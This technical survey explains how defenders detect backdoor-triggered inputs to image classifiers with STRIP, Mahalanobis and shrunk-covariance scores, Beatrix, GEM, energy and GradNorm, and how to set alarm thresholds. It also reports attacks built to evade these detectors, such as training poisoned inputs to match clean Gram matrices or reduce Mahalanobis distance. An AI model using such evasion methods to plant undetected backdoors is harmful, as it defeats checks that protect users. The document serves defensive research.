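The other assumption is that blending makes the model less certain about clean inputs. It fails if the overlay is too weak or belongs to the same class as the input, or if the input has a feature so distinctive that the model recognises it in almost any blend. It also fails if the model confidently assigns blends to one class or another, as the MNIST model often did.

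In the histogram, the clean inputs' entropies cluster near zero, where the poisoned inputs should be. The defender then has to choose between a tiny threshold, which may miss poisoned inputs, and a high false alarm rate. Unlike the loss of a trigger, the defender can detect this problem before deploying the model, because it appears in the clean scores alone. The defender can respond with a stronger blend or with overlays from classes other than the predicted one, but a stronger blend is also more likely to destroy the trigger.

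STRIP cannot separate triggered inputs from clean ones if the model is equally uncertain about both. In *Like Oil and Water*, Panaitescu-Liess, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran STRIP on a model trained to perform well on under-represented groups in its data. Such training uses strong regularisation, which limits how closely a model can fit its training examples. No entropy threshold caught the triggered inputs without also flagging clean ones. The researchers suggest that the regularised model was rarely very confident, so entropy was high for all inputs. Both of their data sets also had only two classes, which caps entropy at 1 bit and leaves less room for a difference between clean and triggered inputs.

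### Running cost

Running the model accounts for almost all of the delay. Gao and colleagues measured 6.1 milliseconds for ten copies, of which making the blends took only 0.1. They report an overhead of 1.32 times the normal running time, which covers only the check. Running the prediction and then the check would take about 2.3 times as long as the prediction alone.

Ten predictions took only slightly longer than one because the graphics processor handled them as a batch. On hardware with no spare capacity, running STRIP with ten copies would take closer to 11 times as long as an ordinary prediction, or 101 times as long with 100 copies. Guo and colleagues put STRIP's running time at more than six times that of the original model, and the time-series test in *TimeGuard* works out at about 111 times. A defender therefore needs to measure the delay with the chosen N on the system that will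 run the detector.

Gao and colleagues suggest shortening the wait by running the blended copies in parallel on several replicas of the model. This does not reduce the number of predictions, so a defender who pays a remote service for each query would still pay for eleven queries to check one input with ten copies.

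## Fitting a Mahalanobis-distance detector to the model's features

A Mahalanobis-distance detector checks whether an input's features look like those of clean inputs, so, unlike STRIP, it doesn't require the trigger to survive blending. It scales distance by how much clean features vary, so a small difference counts for a lot in a direction where clean inputs hardly vary.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, fitted this detector to the network's training data. A defender who holds only a clean validation set can follow the same steps:

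1. Run the model on every validation image and record its features, f(x).
2. Average the features of each class c to get the class mean μ_c.
3. Subtract the class mean from each image's features and compute one covariance matrix, W, from all the differences.
4. For an incoming input, compute the squared distance from its features to every class mean.
5. Take the smallest distance as the score and flag the input if it is at or above the threshold.

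The score and the shared covariance matrix are

s(x) = min_c (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ W⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

W = (1/N) Σ_c Σ_{i in c} (f(x_i) − μ_c)(f(x_i) − μ_c)ᵀ

where N is the number of validation images. The diagonal of W holds the variance of each feature within a class, and the other entries describe how pairs of features vary together. Lee and colleagues put a minus sign in front of the score, so in their version a low value is suspicious. GEM uses the same means and covariance, and its average results in *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* were almost identical.

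### An example with two features

Suppose a traffic-sign model has two features and two classes. The mean for stop signs is (0, 0) and the mean for speed-limit signs is (10, 0). Within each class, both features have a variance of 4 and their covariance is 3, so they tend to rise and fall together. An input whose features differ from a class mean by (a, b) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of (4a² − 6ab + 4b²) / 7.

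| Input | Features | Difference from the speed-limit mean | Euclidean distance | Squared Mahalanobis distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean speed-limit sign | (13, 3) | (3, 3) | 4.24 | 2.57 |
| Stop sign with the trigger | (8, 2) | (−2, 2) | 2.83 | 8.00 |

The speed-limit mean is the nearest class mean for both inputs. The poisoned sign is closer to that mean than the clean one in Euclidean (straight-line) distance, but farther in Mahalanobis distance, because it combines a low first feature with a high second one, which is rare among clean signs. If the clean features are Gaussian, 5% of clean inputs have a squared Mahalanobis distance above 5.99. With that threshold, the detector flags the poisoned sign and passes the clean one.

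Lee and colleagues made the same comparison with a network trained on CIFAR-10, using photographs of other objects as the unfamiliar inputs. Mahalanobis distance separated the two groups better than Euclidean distance or maximum softmax probability.

### Choosing the mean and the layer

**Nearest or predicted class.** The detector can measure the distance to the nearest class mean or to the mean of the model's predicted class. The predicted-class distance is always at least as large as the nearest-class distance. It is useful when, for example, a poisoned stop sign still has features typical of stop signs but the model classifies it as a speed-limit sign.

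This is unlikely in the last layer, because the model computes its prediction directly from that layer's features. Lee and colleagues found that assigning each image to the nearest mean was about as accurate as the network's prediction, so the two choices usually agree there. The difference matters more in earlier layers, where a poisoned input may still resemble its original class.

**The detector can use one mean per class or one overall mean.** A single mean for all clean inputs needs no class labels, but differences between classes then count as ordinary variation. In the example, if the classes are equally common, the overall mean is (5, 0) and the variance of the first feature grows from 4 to 29. The clean sign now scores 3.49 and the poisoned sign 1.08, so the detector wrongly ranks the clean sign as more suspicious.

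The damage is likely to be smaller with many features. The means of ten classes differ along at most nine directions, so with 512 features a poisoned input can still stand out along the other 503.

A third option, the relative Mahalanobis score, subtracts the distance to the overall mean from the distance to the nearest class mean. In the example, the clean sign scores about −0.9 and the poisoned sign scores 6.9. Müller and Hein (2025) tested this score on 44 image classifiers in *Mahalanobis++* and found that it barely helped. At a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images, the relative score accepted an average of 41.8% of unfamiliar ones, compared with 42.5% for the standard score.

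The features usually come from the last layer before the class scores, but earlier layers often worked better in tests by Lee and colleagues. They averaged each channel of a convolutional layer over the image to limit the number of features, then combined the distances from several layers in a weighted sum. On a CIFAR-10 network with a 5% false alarm rate, the last layer's distance alone caught 54.5% of photographs of house numbers, and the weighted sum caught 91.5%.

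A backdoor defender can't learn the weights as Lee and colleagues did, from 1,000 normal images and 1,000 of the unfamiliar images they wanted to detect, because the defender has no poisoned inputs to learn from. When they learned the settings from adversarial images instead, the detection rate for house numbers fell from 91.9% to 41.9% for a network trained on CIFAR-100. Some detectors for text models avoid the weights by adding up the distances from all layers.

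The size of the layer matters too. Xian and colleagues normally take the features just after the last convolutional layer, but in the VGG19 network that layer has 25,088 outputs. They judged this impractical and used a later layer with 4,096.

### Too few images for 512 features

The score divides by the variance of clean features in each direction, but a small validation set has no variance in some directions. With a ten-class model and the ten clean inputs per class that Fu and colleagues allow, the ten differences from each class mean add up to zero, so nine of them determine the tenth. Each class therefore contributes at most nine independent directions, and the rank of W is at most 90.

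With 512 features, W is a 512 × 512 matrix with zero variance in at least 422 directions, so it has no inverse. The problem is easier to see if the score is written as a sum over the principal directions of W:

Σ_j d_j² / λ_j

Here d_j is the input's difference from the class mean along direction j, and λ_j is the variance of clean features in that direction. At least 422 of the terms divide by zero. Fu and colleagues report that existing detectors returned errors when features were linearly dependent, because the detectors must invert the covariance matrix.

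Some software avoids the error message by using a pseudo-inverse, which drops the directions with zero variance. The problem is then harder to notice, because the detector still runs but ignores most of the feature space. A trigger that changes the features only in the 422 dropped directions adds nothing to the score.

With ten classes and 512 features, the defender needs at least 522 clean images for the covariance matrix W to be invertible. Even with more images, W can be a poor estimate. Suppose the features are exactly Gaussian and the defender has 1,000 clean images, 100 per class. The average squared distance of these images from their own class means is exactly 512, because the defender used them to compute W. New clean images average about 1,080, because W underestimates the variance in many directions.

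A threshold set on the fitted images would therefore flag almost every new clean input. The defender has to set it on clean images not used in the fit. But splitting the 1,000 images in half leaves only 500 for fitting, which limits the rank of W to 490 and again makes W impossible to invert.

### Shrinking the covariance matrix

Xian and colleagues solve the rank problem by mixing the covariance matrix with a much simpler one. Their score, shrunk-covariance Mahalanobis (SCM), is

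s(x) = (f(x) − μ)ᵀ M_β⁻¹ (f(x) − μ), where M_β = (1 − β) S + β (Tr(S)/d) I

Here μ is the mean of all the clean features, S is their covariance around that single mean, and d is the number of features. Tr(S)/d is the average variance of a feature, I is the identity matrix, and β is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the amount of shrinkage.

Shrinkage pulls the variance in every direction towards the average. If λ_j is the original variance and λ̄ the average, the new variance is (1 − β)λ_j + βλ̄, which is above zero even when λ_j is zero. Suppose 90 directions have variance 1 and the other 422 have none, so the average is 0.176. With β = 0.5, the variances become 0.588 and 0.088. A difference of one unit now adds 1.7 to the score in one of the 90 directions and 11.4 in one of the others. The detector can therefore use all 512 directions, and a change still raises the score more in directions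 where clean images showed no variation.

At β = 1, every direction has the same variance, so the score ranks inputs by Euclidean distance from the overall mean. A lower β keeps more of the measured covariance, including its errors.

To choose β, Xian and colleagues split the clean validation set into a larger and a smaller part and fit the detector to the larger one. They then look for a value at which the two parts' scores do not differ significantly under a two-sample Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. This guards against the detector scoring new images differently from those it was fitted to. They chose 0.5 for CIFAR-10 and the German traffic signs, 0.1 for Tiny ImageNet (200 classes of small photographs) and 0.7 for text.

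This procedure uses only clean inputs, so it cannot show which β would detect the most poisoned ones. Xian and colleagues describe the effect of β on AUROC as minimal, which was true for six of the ten attacks they tried on traffic signs. Against the source-specific attack TaCT, however, AUROC fell from 0.77 to 0.67 as β rose from 0.3 to 0.6.

Shrinkage does not fix the problem of using a single mean. In the two-feature example, SCM with β = 0.5 gives the clean sign a score of 3.42 and the poisoned sign 0.72, so the clean sign still looks more anomalous. A defender with labelled images could instead shrink W and keep the class means.

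### The optimal rule, and what SCM leaves out

The single mean comes from the theory behind SCM. Xian and colleagues start with an idealised case in which they can derive the best possible detector. They make three assumptions:

- Clean inputs follow one Gaussian distribution with mean zero and covariance C.
- The classifier is linear and predicts the target class when θᵀx > 0, where θ is its vector of weights.
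- The trigger adds the same vector γ, of known length c, to every input.

Poisoned inputs then follow the same Gaussian distribution, shifted by γ. The model assigns a share Φ(θᵀγ / √(θᵀCθ)) of them to the target class, where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function. Only θᵀγ depends on the trigger, and it is largest when γ points in the same direction as θ, so the most effective trigger is γ* = cθ/‖θ‖. If the attacker chose this trigger, a defender who has the model can calculate it.

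The defender now knows how both clean and poisoned inputs are distributed. In that situation, a standard result in statistics, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the test with the highest detection rate for any given false alarm rate. It ranks inputs by a likelihood ratio, the probability density of the input under the poisoned distribution divided by its density under the clean one. For these two Gaussians, the ranking is the same as that of

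s*(x) = exp(xᵀC⁻¹x − (x − γ*)ᵀC⁻¹(x − γ*))

The exponent is the squared distance from the clean mean minus the squared distance from the poisoned mean. Multiplying it out gives 2γ*ᵀC⁻¹x − γ*ᵀC⁻¹γ*. The term xᵀC⁻¹x cancels, so the optimal rule depends only on how far the input has moved in the direction the trigger would move it, not on its overall distance from the clean mean.

In practice, the defender knows neither distribution, and a deep network has no simple formula for its trigger. SCM therefore uses only the first distance, estimated from clean features. Xian and colleagues present Mahalanobis distance as the optimal rule for known Gaussian distributions, but their theorem applies to the difference between the two distances, so its guarantee does not cover SCM.

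The loss can be large. Suppose there are 512 Gaussian features with a known covariance, and the trigger shifts them by a Mahalanobis distance of 4. At a 5% false alarm rate, the optimal rule catches 99% of poisoned inputs. Distance from the clean mean catches only about 13%, because random variation in the other 511 directions hides the shift. Catching 95% requires a shift of almost 11 using distance from the clean mean, compared with 3.3 using the optimal rule.

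In return, the distance score can detect a large change in any direction, which suits a defender who knows nothing about the trigger. Xian and colleagues also tested the likelihood-ratio score using the real triggers and found that it distinguished clean from poisoned data for a range of attacks. That supports the theory, but a defender cannot repeat the test without the trigger. The evidence for SCM itself is its test results, including an AUROC of at least 0.92 against each of the ten attacks on CIFAR-10.

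### When clean features are not Gaussian

Mahalanobis distance ranks inputs well if clean features are roughly Gaussian, with a similar spread in every class, and poisoned features lie away from them. Lee and colleagues justify the Gaussian assumption by noting that if every class has Gaussian features with the same covariance, the probability of each class given the features has exactly the softmax form. Features with other distributions can also lead to that form, and they say only that the features "might" be Gaussian.

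Müller and Hein found that features often break the detector's assumption that each class follows a Gaussian distribution with the same covariance. In several large image models, extreme values were much more common than in a Gaussian distribution, and the spread differed between classes. The length of the feature vector also varied far more than expected.

In SwinV2, one of the models, inputs with short feature vectors had low Mahalanobis distances whether or not they were familiar. The detector often missed plain black or single-colour images, probably because they activate the network so little. To correct this, Müller and Hein divide each feature vector by its length before fitting and scoring. This cut the average share of unfamiliar images accepted across the 44 models from 42.5% to 34.9%, and improved detection in all but three. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection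 Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) lists the standard and length-normalised scores as separate methods.

These tests used unfamiliar images, so they don't show whether the remedy helps against backdoors. Dividing each feature vector by its length should help if a trigger produces short vectors, but it would remove the evidence if the trigger mainly makes them unusually long.

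Ma, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *The "Beatrix" Resurrections*, tested the Gaussian assumption on a model with a dynamic (sample-specific) backdoor. They used the Shapiro–Wilk test, which checks whether a set of values could have come from a normal distribution. About 60% of features failed at the 95% confidence level. If all the features were normal, only about 5% would fail by chance.

The result shows that the assumption is false for most features, but not how much this harms detection, because with enough data the test rejects normality even when the departure from it is small. Ma and colleagues were mainly arguing against SCAn, which models clean and poisoned features as two Gaussian groups with the same covariance. A Mahalanobis detector assumes nothing about the shape of the poisoned group. A defender can also control false alarms when the features are not Gaussian by setting the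 threshold from the ranked scores of held-out clean images, so the harm is more likely to be missed poisoned inputs.

An attacker can target the other assumption, that poisoned features lie away from clean ones. Xian and colleagues tested SCM on traffic signs against an attack designed to reduce the Mahalanobis distance between clean and poisoned inputs. Its AUROC was 0.82, compared with 0.99 against an ordinary patch.

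### Beatrix and Gram matrices

Beatrix, the detector that Ma and colleagues propose, avoids both the Gaussian model and the covariance inverse. It looks at the channels of a convolutional layer, each of which responds to some pattern across the image, and records which channels are active in the same places. If v is a matrix with one row per channel and one column per position in the image, this information is in the Gram matrix

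G = vvᵀ

Each entry of G is large when its two channels are strongly active at the same positions. Beatrix also computes versions of G from higher powers of the activations, usually up to the fourth, which give more weight to the strongest ones.

Beatrix uses clean images of each class to find the median of every entry and its median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median. Extreme values affect these two figures less than they affect a mean and standard deviation. The normal range for an entry is the median plus or minus ten MADs. If the median is 20 and the MAD is 1, the range is 10 to 30. A value of 25 then adds nothing to the score, while a value of 45 adds (45 − 30) / 30 = 0.5. The final score is the average of these amounts over all entries, using the ranges for the class the model predicts.

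Beatrix treats each entry separately, so it has no large matrix to invert and needs few clean images. Ma and colleagues used 30 per class in their main tests, and eight were enough to identify the target class of a backdoored model. To set the threshold, they repeatedly hold back some of the clean images and score them with ranges calculated from the rest, so that no image is scored with ranges it helped set.

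The Gram matrix can also reveal poisoned inputs whose average features match those of clean ones. The expected value of G depends on the covariance of the activations as well as their mean, so it changes if a trigger alters which channels are active together. Ma and colleagues compared Beatrix with SCAn on CIFAR-10 using the F1 score, which combines the share of poisoned inputs caught with the share of alarms that are correct. Beatrix scored 97.2% against both fixed and dynamic triggers, while SCAn scored 93.5% against fixed triggers and 33.0% against dynamic ones.

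Ma and colleagues also tested an attack that trains the model to give poisoned and clean images similar Gram matrices. On CIFAR-10, a moderate version reduced Beatrix's detection rate to 83.3% at a 5% false-alarm rate, while the model remained 89.8% accurate on clean images. A stronger version cut detection to 40.5%, but accuracy on clean images fell to 69.5%, which a buyer would probably notice in ordinary testing.

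## Computing the GEM score, and how it differs from energy and gradient scores

GEM uses the same class means and covariance matrix as a Mahalanobis-distance detector, but it adds up a contribution from every class instead of keeping only the distance to the nearest one. The "G" stands for "Gaussian", and the score involves no gradients. "Energy" refers to an older score that a defender can compute from the logits alone.

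### The energy score

Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020), in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*, proposed energy as a replacement for maximum softmax probability. If z_c is the logit for class c, the energy of an input is

E(x) = −log Σ_c exp(z_c)

Normal inputs should have low energy, so the detector flags high values. The full formula also divides the logits by a temperature, but Liu and colleagues found that raising it above 1 made detection worse, so the defender can leave it at 1 and has nothing to tune.

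The largest logit dominates the sum, so −E(x) is usually close to that logit. Maximum softmax probability discards its size, because

log max_c p_c = max_c z_c + E(x)

and the two terms on the right largely cancel. Adding 5 to every logit changes no probability, but it lowers the energy by 5. Liu and colleagues give a real pair of images as an example. A CIFAR-10 model assigned top probabilities of 1.0 to a CIFAR-10 image and 0.99 to an unfamiliar photograph of a house number, while their energies were −11.19 and −7.11.

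The CIFAR-10 model was tested on six sets of unfamiliar images, at a threshold that accepted 95% of normal images. It accepted an average of 51.0% of the unfamiliar images with maximum softmax probability and 33.0% with energy. The average AUROC rose only from 0.909 to 0.919 with energy, and it fell on two of the six sets. With CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, the share of unfamiliar images accepted fell from 80.4% to 73.6%.

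Liu and colleagues also fine-tuned the CIFAR-10 model to widen the energy gap, using a large collection of unrelated images as examples of abnormal inputs. That cut the share accepted to 3.3%. Fine-tuning requires a defender who can change the model, and unrelated images would not necessarily teach it anything about a trigger.

### From energy to GEM

GEM has the form of a negative energy, with distances in place of logits:

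GEM(x) = log Σ_c exp(−½ D_c²(x)), where D_c²(x) = (f(x) − μ_c)ᵀ W⁻¹ (f(x) − μ_c)

Here f(x), μ_c and W are the features, class means and shared covariance matrix from the Mahalanobis detector. GEM gives a high score to an input near any class mean and flags inputs with low scores.

The reason for adding the exponentials is that the sum is proportional to a probability density. *Provable Guarantees for Understanding Out-of-distribution Detection* assumes k equally common classes, each with d Gaussian features and the same covariance W. The density of clean inputs is then

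p(x) = (1/k) Σ_c (1/β) exp(−½ D_c²(x)), where β = √((2π)^d |W|)

and |W| is the determinant of W. Taking logs gives

log p(x) = GEM(x) − log(kβ)

The last term is the same for every input, so GEM ranks inputs in the same order as the density does. If some classes are more common than others, the defender can multiply each exponential by the class's share of clean inputs. If one class is ten times rarer than another, inputs close to its mean then score about 2.3 lower than inputs equally close to the other class's mean.

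Morteza and Li call a detector that thresholds the true density of clean inputs "ideal" and prove that GEM makes the same decisions. Such a detector has the highest detection rate for a given false alarm rate if abnormal inputs are spread evenly over the feature space, but poisoned inputs are unlikely to be spread this way, since a trigger tends to move features in a particular direction. The proof also assumes Gaussian features with known means and covariance, and most features did not meet this assumption when Ma and colleagues tested a backdoored model.

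### One feature and two classes

Morteza and Li illustrate the score with a single feature x and two equally common classes. The class means are 2 and −2, and the variance within each class is 1. The table lists the scores at three points.

| Position | Maximum softmax probability | Smallest squared distance | GEM | Density of clean inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| x = 0, midway between the means | 0.5 | 4 | −1.31 | 0.054 |
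| x = 2, at a class mean | 0.9997 | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.20 |
| x = 6, far beyond that mean | 0.99999999996 | 16 | −8.00 | 0.00007 |

At x = 6 the squared distances to the two means are 16 and 64, so GEM is log(exp(−8) + exp(−32)), or about −8.00. Softmax uses only the ratio of those two exponentials, which is about 26 billion to one in favour of the nearer class. Maximum softmax probability therefore ranks x = 6 as the most normal of the three points, while Mahalanobis distance and GEM rank it as the least normal. A clean input would almost never land there, because it is four standard deviations from the nearer mean.

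A trigger that pushes features well past the target class would produce an input like the one at x = 6, and GEM would flag it no matter how confident the model was. But if the trigger put the features at x = 2, among clean inputs from the target class, all three detectors would miss it.

The energy score can also fail at x = 6. Suppose the model computes the logits 2x − 2 and −2x − 2. These give the same probabilities as −½(x − 2)² and −½(x + 2)², because both logits are larger by the same amount, ½x². The energies at x = 0, 2 and 6 are then 1.31, −2.00 and −10.00, so x = 6 looks the most normal.

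This counterexample bears on a disagreement about why energy works. Liu and colleagues, including Yixuan Li, argue that energy follows the density of the data, since training raises the logit of the correct class and so lowers the energy of training inputs. Morteza and Li reply that the training loss depends only on the probabilities, and that logits with the same probabilities can have very different energies. Their objection applies to real networks because the last layer computes logits as weighted sums of features, as in the example.

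### Why GEM and Mahalanobis distance nearly agree

Let m be the smallest of the squared distances. Taking the nearest class out of the sum gives

GEM(x) = −½m + log Σ_c exp(−½(D_c²(x) − m))

The nearest class now contributes exactly 1 to the sum, and each of the others contributes between 0 and 1. The sum therefore lies between 1 and k, so

−½m ≤ GEM(x) ≤ −½m + log k

GEM exceeds minus half the smallest squared distance by at most 0.7 with two classes, 2.3 with ten and 6.9 with 1,000. The difference reaches its maximum only if the input is equally far from every class mean, as at x = 0 in the example.

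The two detectors can still rank an input that lies between classes differently. Mahalanobis distance ranks x = 3.9 as more normal than x = 0, because the smallest squared distance is 3.61 at x = 3.9 and 4 at x = 0. GEM ranks x = 0 as more normal, with a score of −1.31 compared with −1.81 at x = 3.9. The density is also higher at x = 0, because both classes contribute inputs near zero.

With ten classes, GEM can reverse the order of two inputs only if their squared distances differ by less than 4.6. For clean inputs with 512 Gaussian features, the squared distances average 512 with a standard deviation of 32, so few pairs are that close. Even then, the order changes only if one of the inputs is nearly the same distance from several classes.

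Mahalanobis distance and GEM perform almost identically in tests. Morteza and Li measured an average AUROC of 0.9324 for Mahalanobis distance and 0.9323 for GEM on CIFAR-10, and 0.8270 and 0.8267 on CIFAR-100. When Fu and colleagues fitted both detectors to ten images per class, the AUROCs were 0.9046 and 0.9045 on CIFAR-10, and 0.8490 and 0.8494 on CIFAR-100. A defender who already uses one detector therefore gains almost nothing by adding the other. Fu and colleagues' backdoor results do show a wide gap between the two, but the formulas alone are unlikely to explain a gap like that in any published table.

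GEM and energy differ much more. On CIFAR-100, energy accepted 73.6% of unfamiliar images at the usual 95% threshold and GEM accepted 57.0%. On CIFAR-10 the averages were 33.0% and 37.2%, but they conceal large differences between the sets of unfamiliar images:

| Unfamiliar images | Accepted by energy | Accepted by GEM |
|---|---|---|
| Textures | 52.8% | 15.1% |
| House numbers | 35.6% | 13.4% |
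| Places | 40.1% | 68.0% |
| Cropped scenes | 8.3% | 39.5% |

Seleznova, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *GradPCA*, found that Mahalanobis distance and similar methods tended to do best on models that had first learned general features from a large data set, while energy did better on models trained from scratch. They suggest that general features suppress the odd behaviour that confidence-like scores such as energy rely on.

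### Exponentials that round to zero

Software that follows the GEM formula literally can fail without an error message. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, exp(−t) becomes exactly zero once t passes about 104, which corresponds to a squared distance of about 208. With 512 features, practically every clean input is farther away than that, so all the exponentials are zero and the score is log 0, or minus infinity.

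If the clean validation images all score minus infinity, the threshold is also minus infinity. A rule that flags scores at or below the threshold will then flag every input, while a rule that flags only scores below it will flag none. The first rule can badly mislead a tester, because it catches 100% of poisoned inputs at what the tester believes is a 5% false alarm rate. The AUROC would be 0.5 because all the scores are tied.

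Using 64-bit numbers raises the limit to a squared distance of about 1,490. That may not be enough, because estimating the covariance matrix from too few images inflates distances, as in the earlier example where new clean inputs averaged about 1,080.

The remedy is to subtract the largest exponent before exponentiating, exactly as in the derivation of the bound. Suppose three classes have squared distances of 512, 520 and 600. The exponents are −256, −260 and −300, and all three exponentials round to zero in 32-bit arithmetic. Taking out −256 gives

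−256 + log(1 + exp(−4) + exp(−44)) = −255.98

Most numerical libraries offer this calculation as a function called log-sum-exp. The energy score requires it too, because the exponential of a logit above about 88 overflows in 32-bit arithmetic. The open-source Python library Detectors computes its energy score this way. A quick check for a GEM detector is to confirm that its scores on clean validation inputs are finite and mostly different from one another.

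### Distance, dimension and the number of classes

Morteza and Li used simulated features to find out what makes detection hard for GEM. They drew 20,000 normal inputs from Gaussian classes with a variance of 1 in every direction. The class means lay at the same distance r from the origin, each in a different direction, and the outliers formed a Gaussian cloud centred on the origin. They then set the detector's threshold to accept 95% of normal inputs and counted the outliers it accepted.

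The share of accepted outliers fell as r grew. It rose when the number of features increased from 100 to 1,000 with r fixed at 10, and rose again when the number of classes increased from 10 to 100.

As with Mahalanobis distance, a shift is harder to detect with GEM when there are more features, because random variation in the other directions hides it. Moving an input 10 units away from a class mean adds 100 to its average squared distance with either 100 or 1,000 features, but the standard deviation of the clean squared distances grows from 14 to 45.

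The number of classes matters because an outlier needs to be close to only one class mean. In the simulation, the outliers are centred at a point equally far from all the means, so with 100 means, random variation is more likely to bring an individual outlier near one of them.

Morteza and Li's theory gives weaker support for these findings than the simulations do. It bounds the gap between the average summed exponentials for normal inputs and for outliers, and that average is a poor guide to how well the score ranks them. With r = 10, the gap in their formula shrinks by only about a billionth of its size as the number of classes rises to 100, far too little to explain the simulation's result. With 512 features, their bound on the average score of outliers is also informative only if r is around 45 or more.

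Indirect evidence from real models suggests that having many classes is a problem. In *On the Importance of Gradients for Detecting Distributional Shifts in the Wild*, Huang, Geng and Li (2021) measured an average AUROC of only 0.62 for Mahalanobis distance on ImageNet, a data set of photographs in 1,000 classes. They suspected that the Gaussian model becomes less workable with so many classes. They did not test GEM, but the bound of 6.9 means it could do little better with the same means and covariance.

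### GradNorm, a score that does use gradients

Huang and colleagues proposed GradNorm, which measures how sensitive a prediction is to small changes in the model's weights. A gradient gives the rate at which some quantity changes as each weight changes. The quantity here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between a uniform prediction u, which gives all k classes a probability of 1/k, and the model's own prediction p:

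KL(u ‖ p) = Σ_c (1/k) log((1/k) / p_c)

It is zero if the model is completely undecided and grows as the prediction becomes more confident. The detector computes the gradient of this divergence with respect to the weights w of the last layer, then adds up the absolute values:

S(x) = Σ_i Σ_c |∂KL(u ‖ p) / ∂w_ic|

Here w_ic is the weight connecting feature i to class c. Huang and colleagues expected familiar inputs to produce larger gradients because models make more decisive predictions on them, so the detector flags low values. The method doesn't need a label for the input, clean data for fitting or examples of abnormal inputs.

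For the last layer, the gradient reduces to a simple product:

S(x) = (1/k) × Σ_i |f_i(x)| × Σ_c |1 − k p_c|

The first sum is the total size of the features, and the second measures how far the probabilities are from uniform. GradNorm multiplies these sums, so a defender who can read the features and probabilities can compute the score without calculating any gradients. The score combines confidence with feature size but, unlike GEM, does not compare the features with those of clean inputs.

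On an ImageNet model and four sets of unfamiliar images, GradNorm did better than the scores it was up against:

| Score | Unfamiliar images accepted | AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| GradNorm | 54.7% | 0.863 |
| Energy | 71.0% | 0.827 |
| Maximum softmax probability | 77.0% | 0.793 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 81.7% | 0.620 |

Both parts of the product contributed. The size of the features alone gave an AUROC of 0.75, and the output part alone gave 0.82. Using the gradients of all the model's weights gave 0.81, which was worse than using only those of the last layer.

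The advantage does not hold for every model. GradNorm's AUROC fell from 0.85 to 0.79 when Huang and colleagues moved from a 101-layer network to one equally deep but three times as wide. *A Simple Test-Time Method for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) reports one comparison in which GradNorm had an AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.94 for energy and 0.91 for maximum softmax probability.

Seleznova and colleagues' detector, GradPCA, uses the direction of the gradient instead of its size. It averages the gradients of clean inputs in each class and finds the main directions in which those averages differ. It flags an input if too little of its gradient lies along those directions. Their tests, like those of GradNorm, used unfamiliar images.

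### Energy and GradNorm on poisoned inputs

A search found no published tests of the plain energy score or GradNorm on poisoned inputs, although work on text models might contain some. Fu and colleagues included the energy score in their out-of-distribution comparison but left it out of their backdoor comparison. *Test-Time Backdoor Detection for Object Detection Models* (2025) compares its own method with five other detectors, including STRIP and SCALE-UP, across 42 backdoored models, but none of the five is an energy or gradient score.

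Several backdoor defences have names similar to these scores but measure different things. *Energy-based Backdoor Defense without Task-Specific Samples and Model Retraining* (Gao, Chen and colleagues, 2024) detects poisoned images with a "transferred energy" method that relies on corrupting the input. After corruption, a poisoned image's original class is more likely to reappear among the model's top predictions. *PureEBM* (2024) reports that poisoned images have higher energy than ordinary ones, but it computes energy with a separate model trained on natural images and aims to clean up training data. *Activation Gradient based Poisoned Sample Detection Against Backdoor Attacks* (2023) uses gradients of activations, whereas GradNorm uses gradients of weights.

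Without tests, a defender can only work out what the formulas imply. The table applies them to the three invented traffic signs from the maximum-softmax example. Its last column gives the second sum in the GradNorm product. With three classes, that sum cannot exceed 4.

| Input | Top probability | Energy | Output part of GradNorm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary stop sign | 0.991 | −6.01 | 3.95 |
| Muddy stop sign, no trigger | 0.547 | −2.60 | 1.28 |
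| Stop sign with the trigger | 0.9996 | −10.00 | 4.00 |

The poisoned sign has the lowest energy of the three, so the usual energy rule accepts it as normal. GradNorm would flag it only if the trigger also made the features unusually small. Some triggers work by strongly activating neurons, which would raise the GradNorm score and make the input look even more normal.

Reversing the energy rule looks more promising than reversing the rule for maximum softmax probability, because energy has no limit like the probability's maximum of 1, near which confident inputs bunch together. If 95% of clean signs had energies above −8, flagging anything lower would catch the poisoned sign at a 5% false alarm rate. This would still miss a backdoor that produced logits no larger than those of confident clean inputs, and a defender cannot tell from the clean validation set which kind of backdoor a model has.

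PyTorch-OOD, an open-source library, includes energy, GradNorm, Mahalanobis distance and maximum softmax probability, so a researcher with a deliberately backdoored model could easily run all four on the same poisoned inputs.

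## Setting the alarm threshold and knowing what it guarantees

A defender can turn any of the four scores into a decision by ranking the scores of clean inputs and flagging any input whose score would rank near the suspicious end. In the rules below, a high score is suspicious, so STRIP's entropy and the GEM score need a minus sign.

### Ranking the clean scores

Suppose the defender has scores for 1,000 clean validation images and wants a 5% false alarm rate. The simplest rule is to set the threshold at the 50th highest score. A new clean input is equally likely to take any of the 1,001 places in the ranking, so its chance of an alarm is 50/1,001, just under 5%. For n images and a target rate α, the threshold is the j-th highest score, where j is α(n + 1) rounded down. The rule uses only the order of the scores, so it works for any distribution and avoids the problems of fitting a bell curve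 to STRIP's entropies.

Statisticians call this a split-conformal threshold. *IDEA* uses one for every detector in its experiments and notes that STRIP and Mahalanobis distance, as originally published, had no such bound on false alarms.

The 5% false alarm rate is an average over all the validation sets the defender might have collected, but the defender sets the threshold from only one set and applies it to every later input. *RPP* (Lin, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a method for filtering poisoned samples out of training data, uses a known result about how much the true rate can differ from the target. If the threshold is the j-th highest of n validation scores, the true false alarm rate follows a Beta(j, n + 1 − j) distribution. With 1,000 images and a 5% target, the true rate has a 95% chance of lying between 3.7% and 6.4%. With 100 images, the range is 1.6% to 9.9%.

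If the validation set is unrepresentative by chance, the resulting error does not average out over later inputs. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) illustrates how a validation set with unusually low scores makes all later inputs look more suspicious. *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values* (2021) therefore develops a stronger guarantee that holds for the specific validation set used, though this reduced the average power to detect outliers in its simulations.

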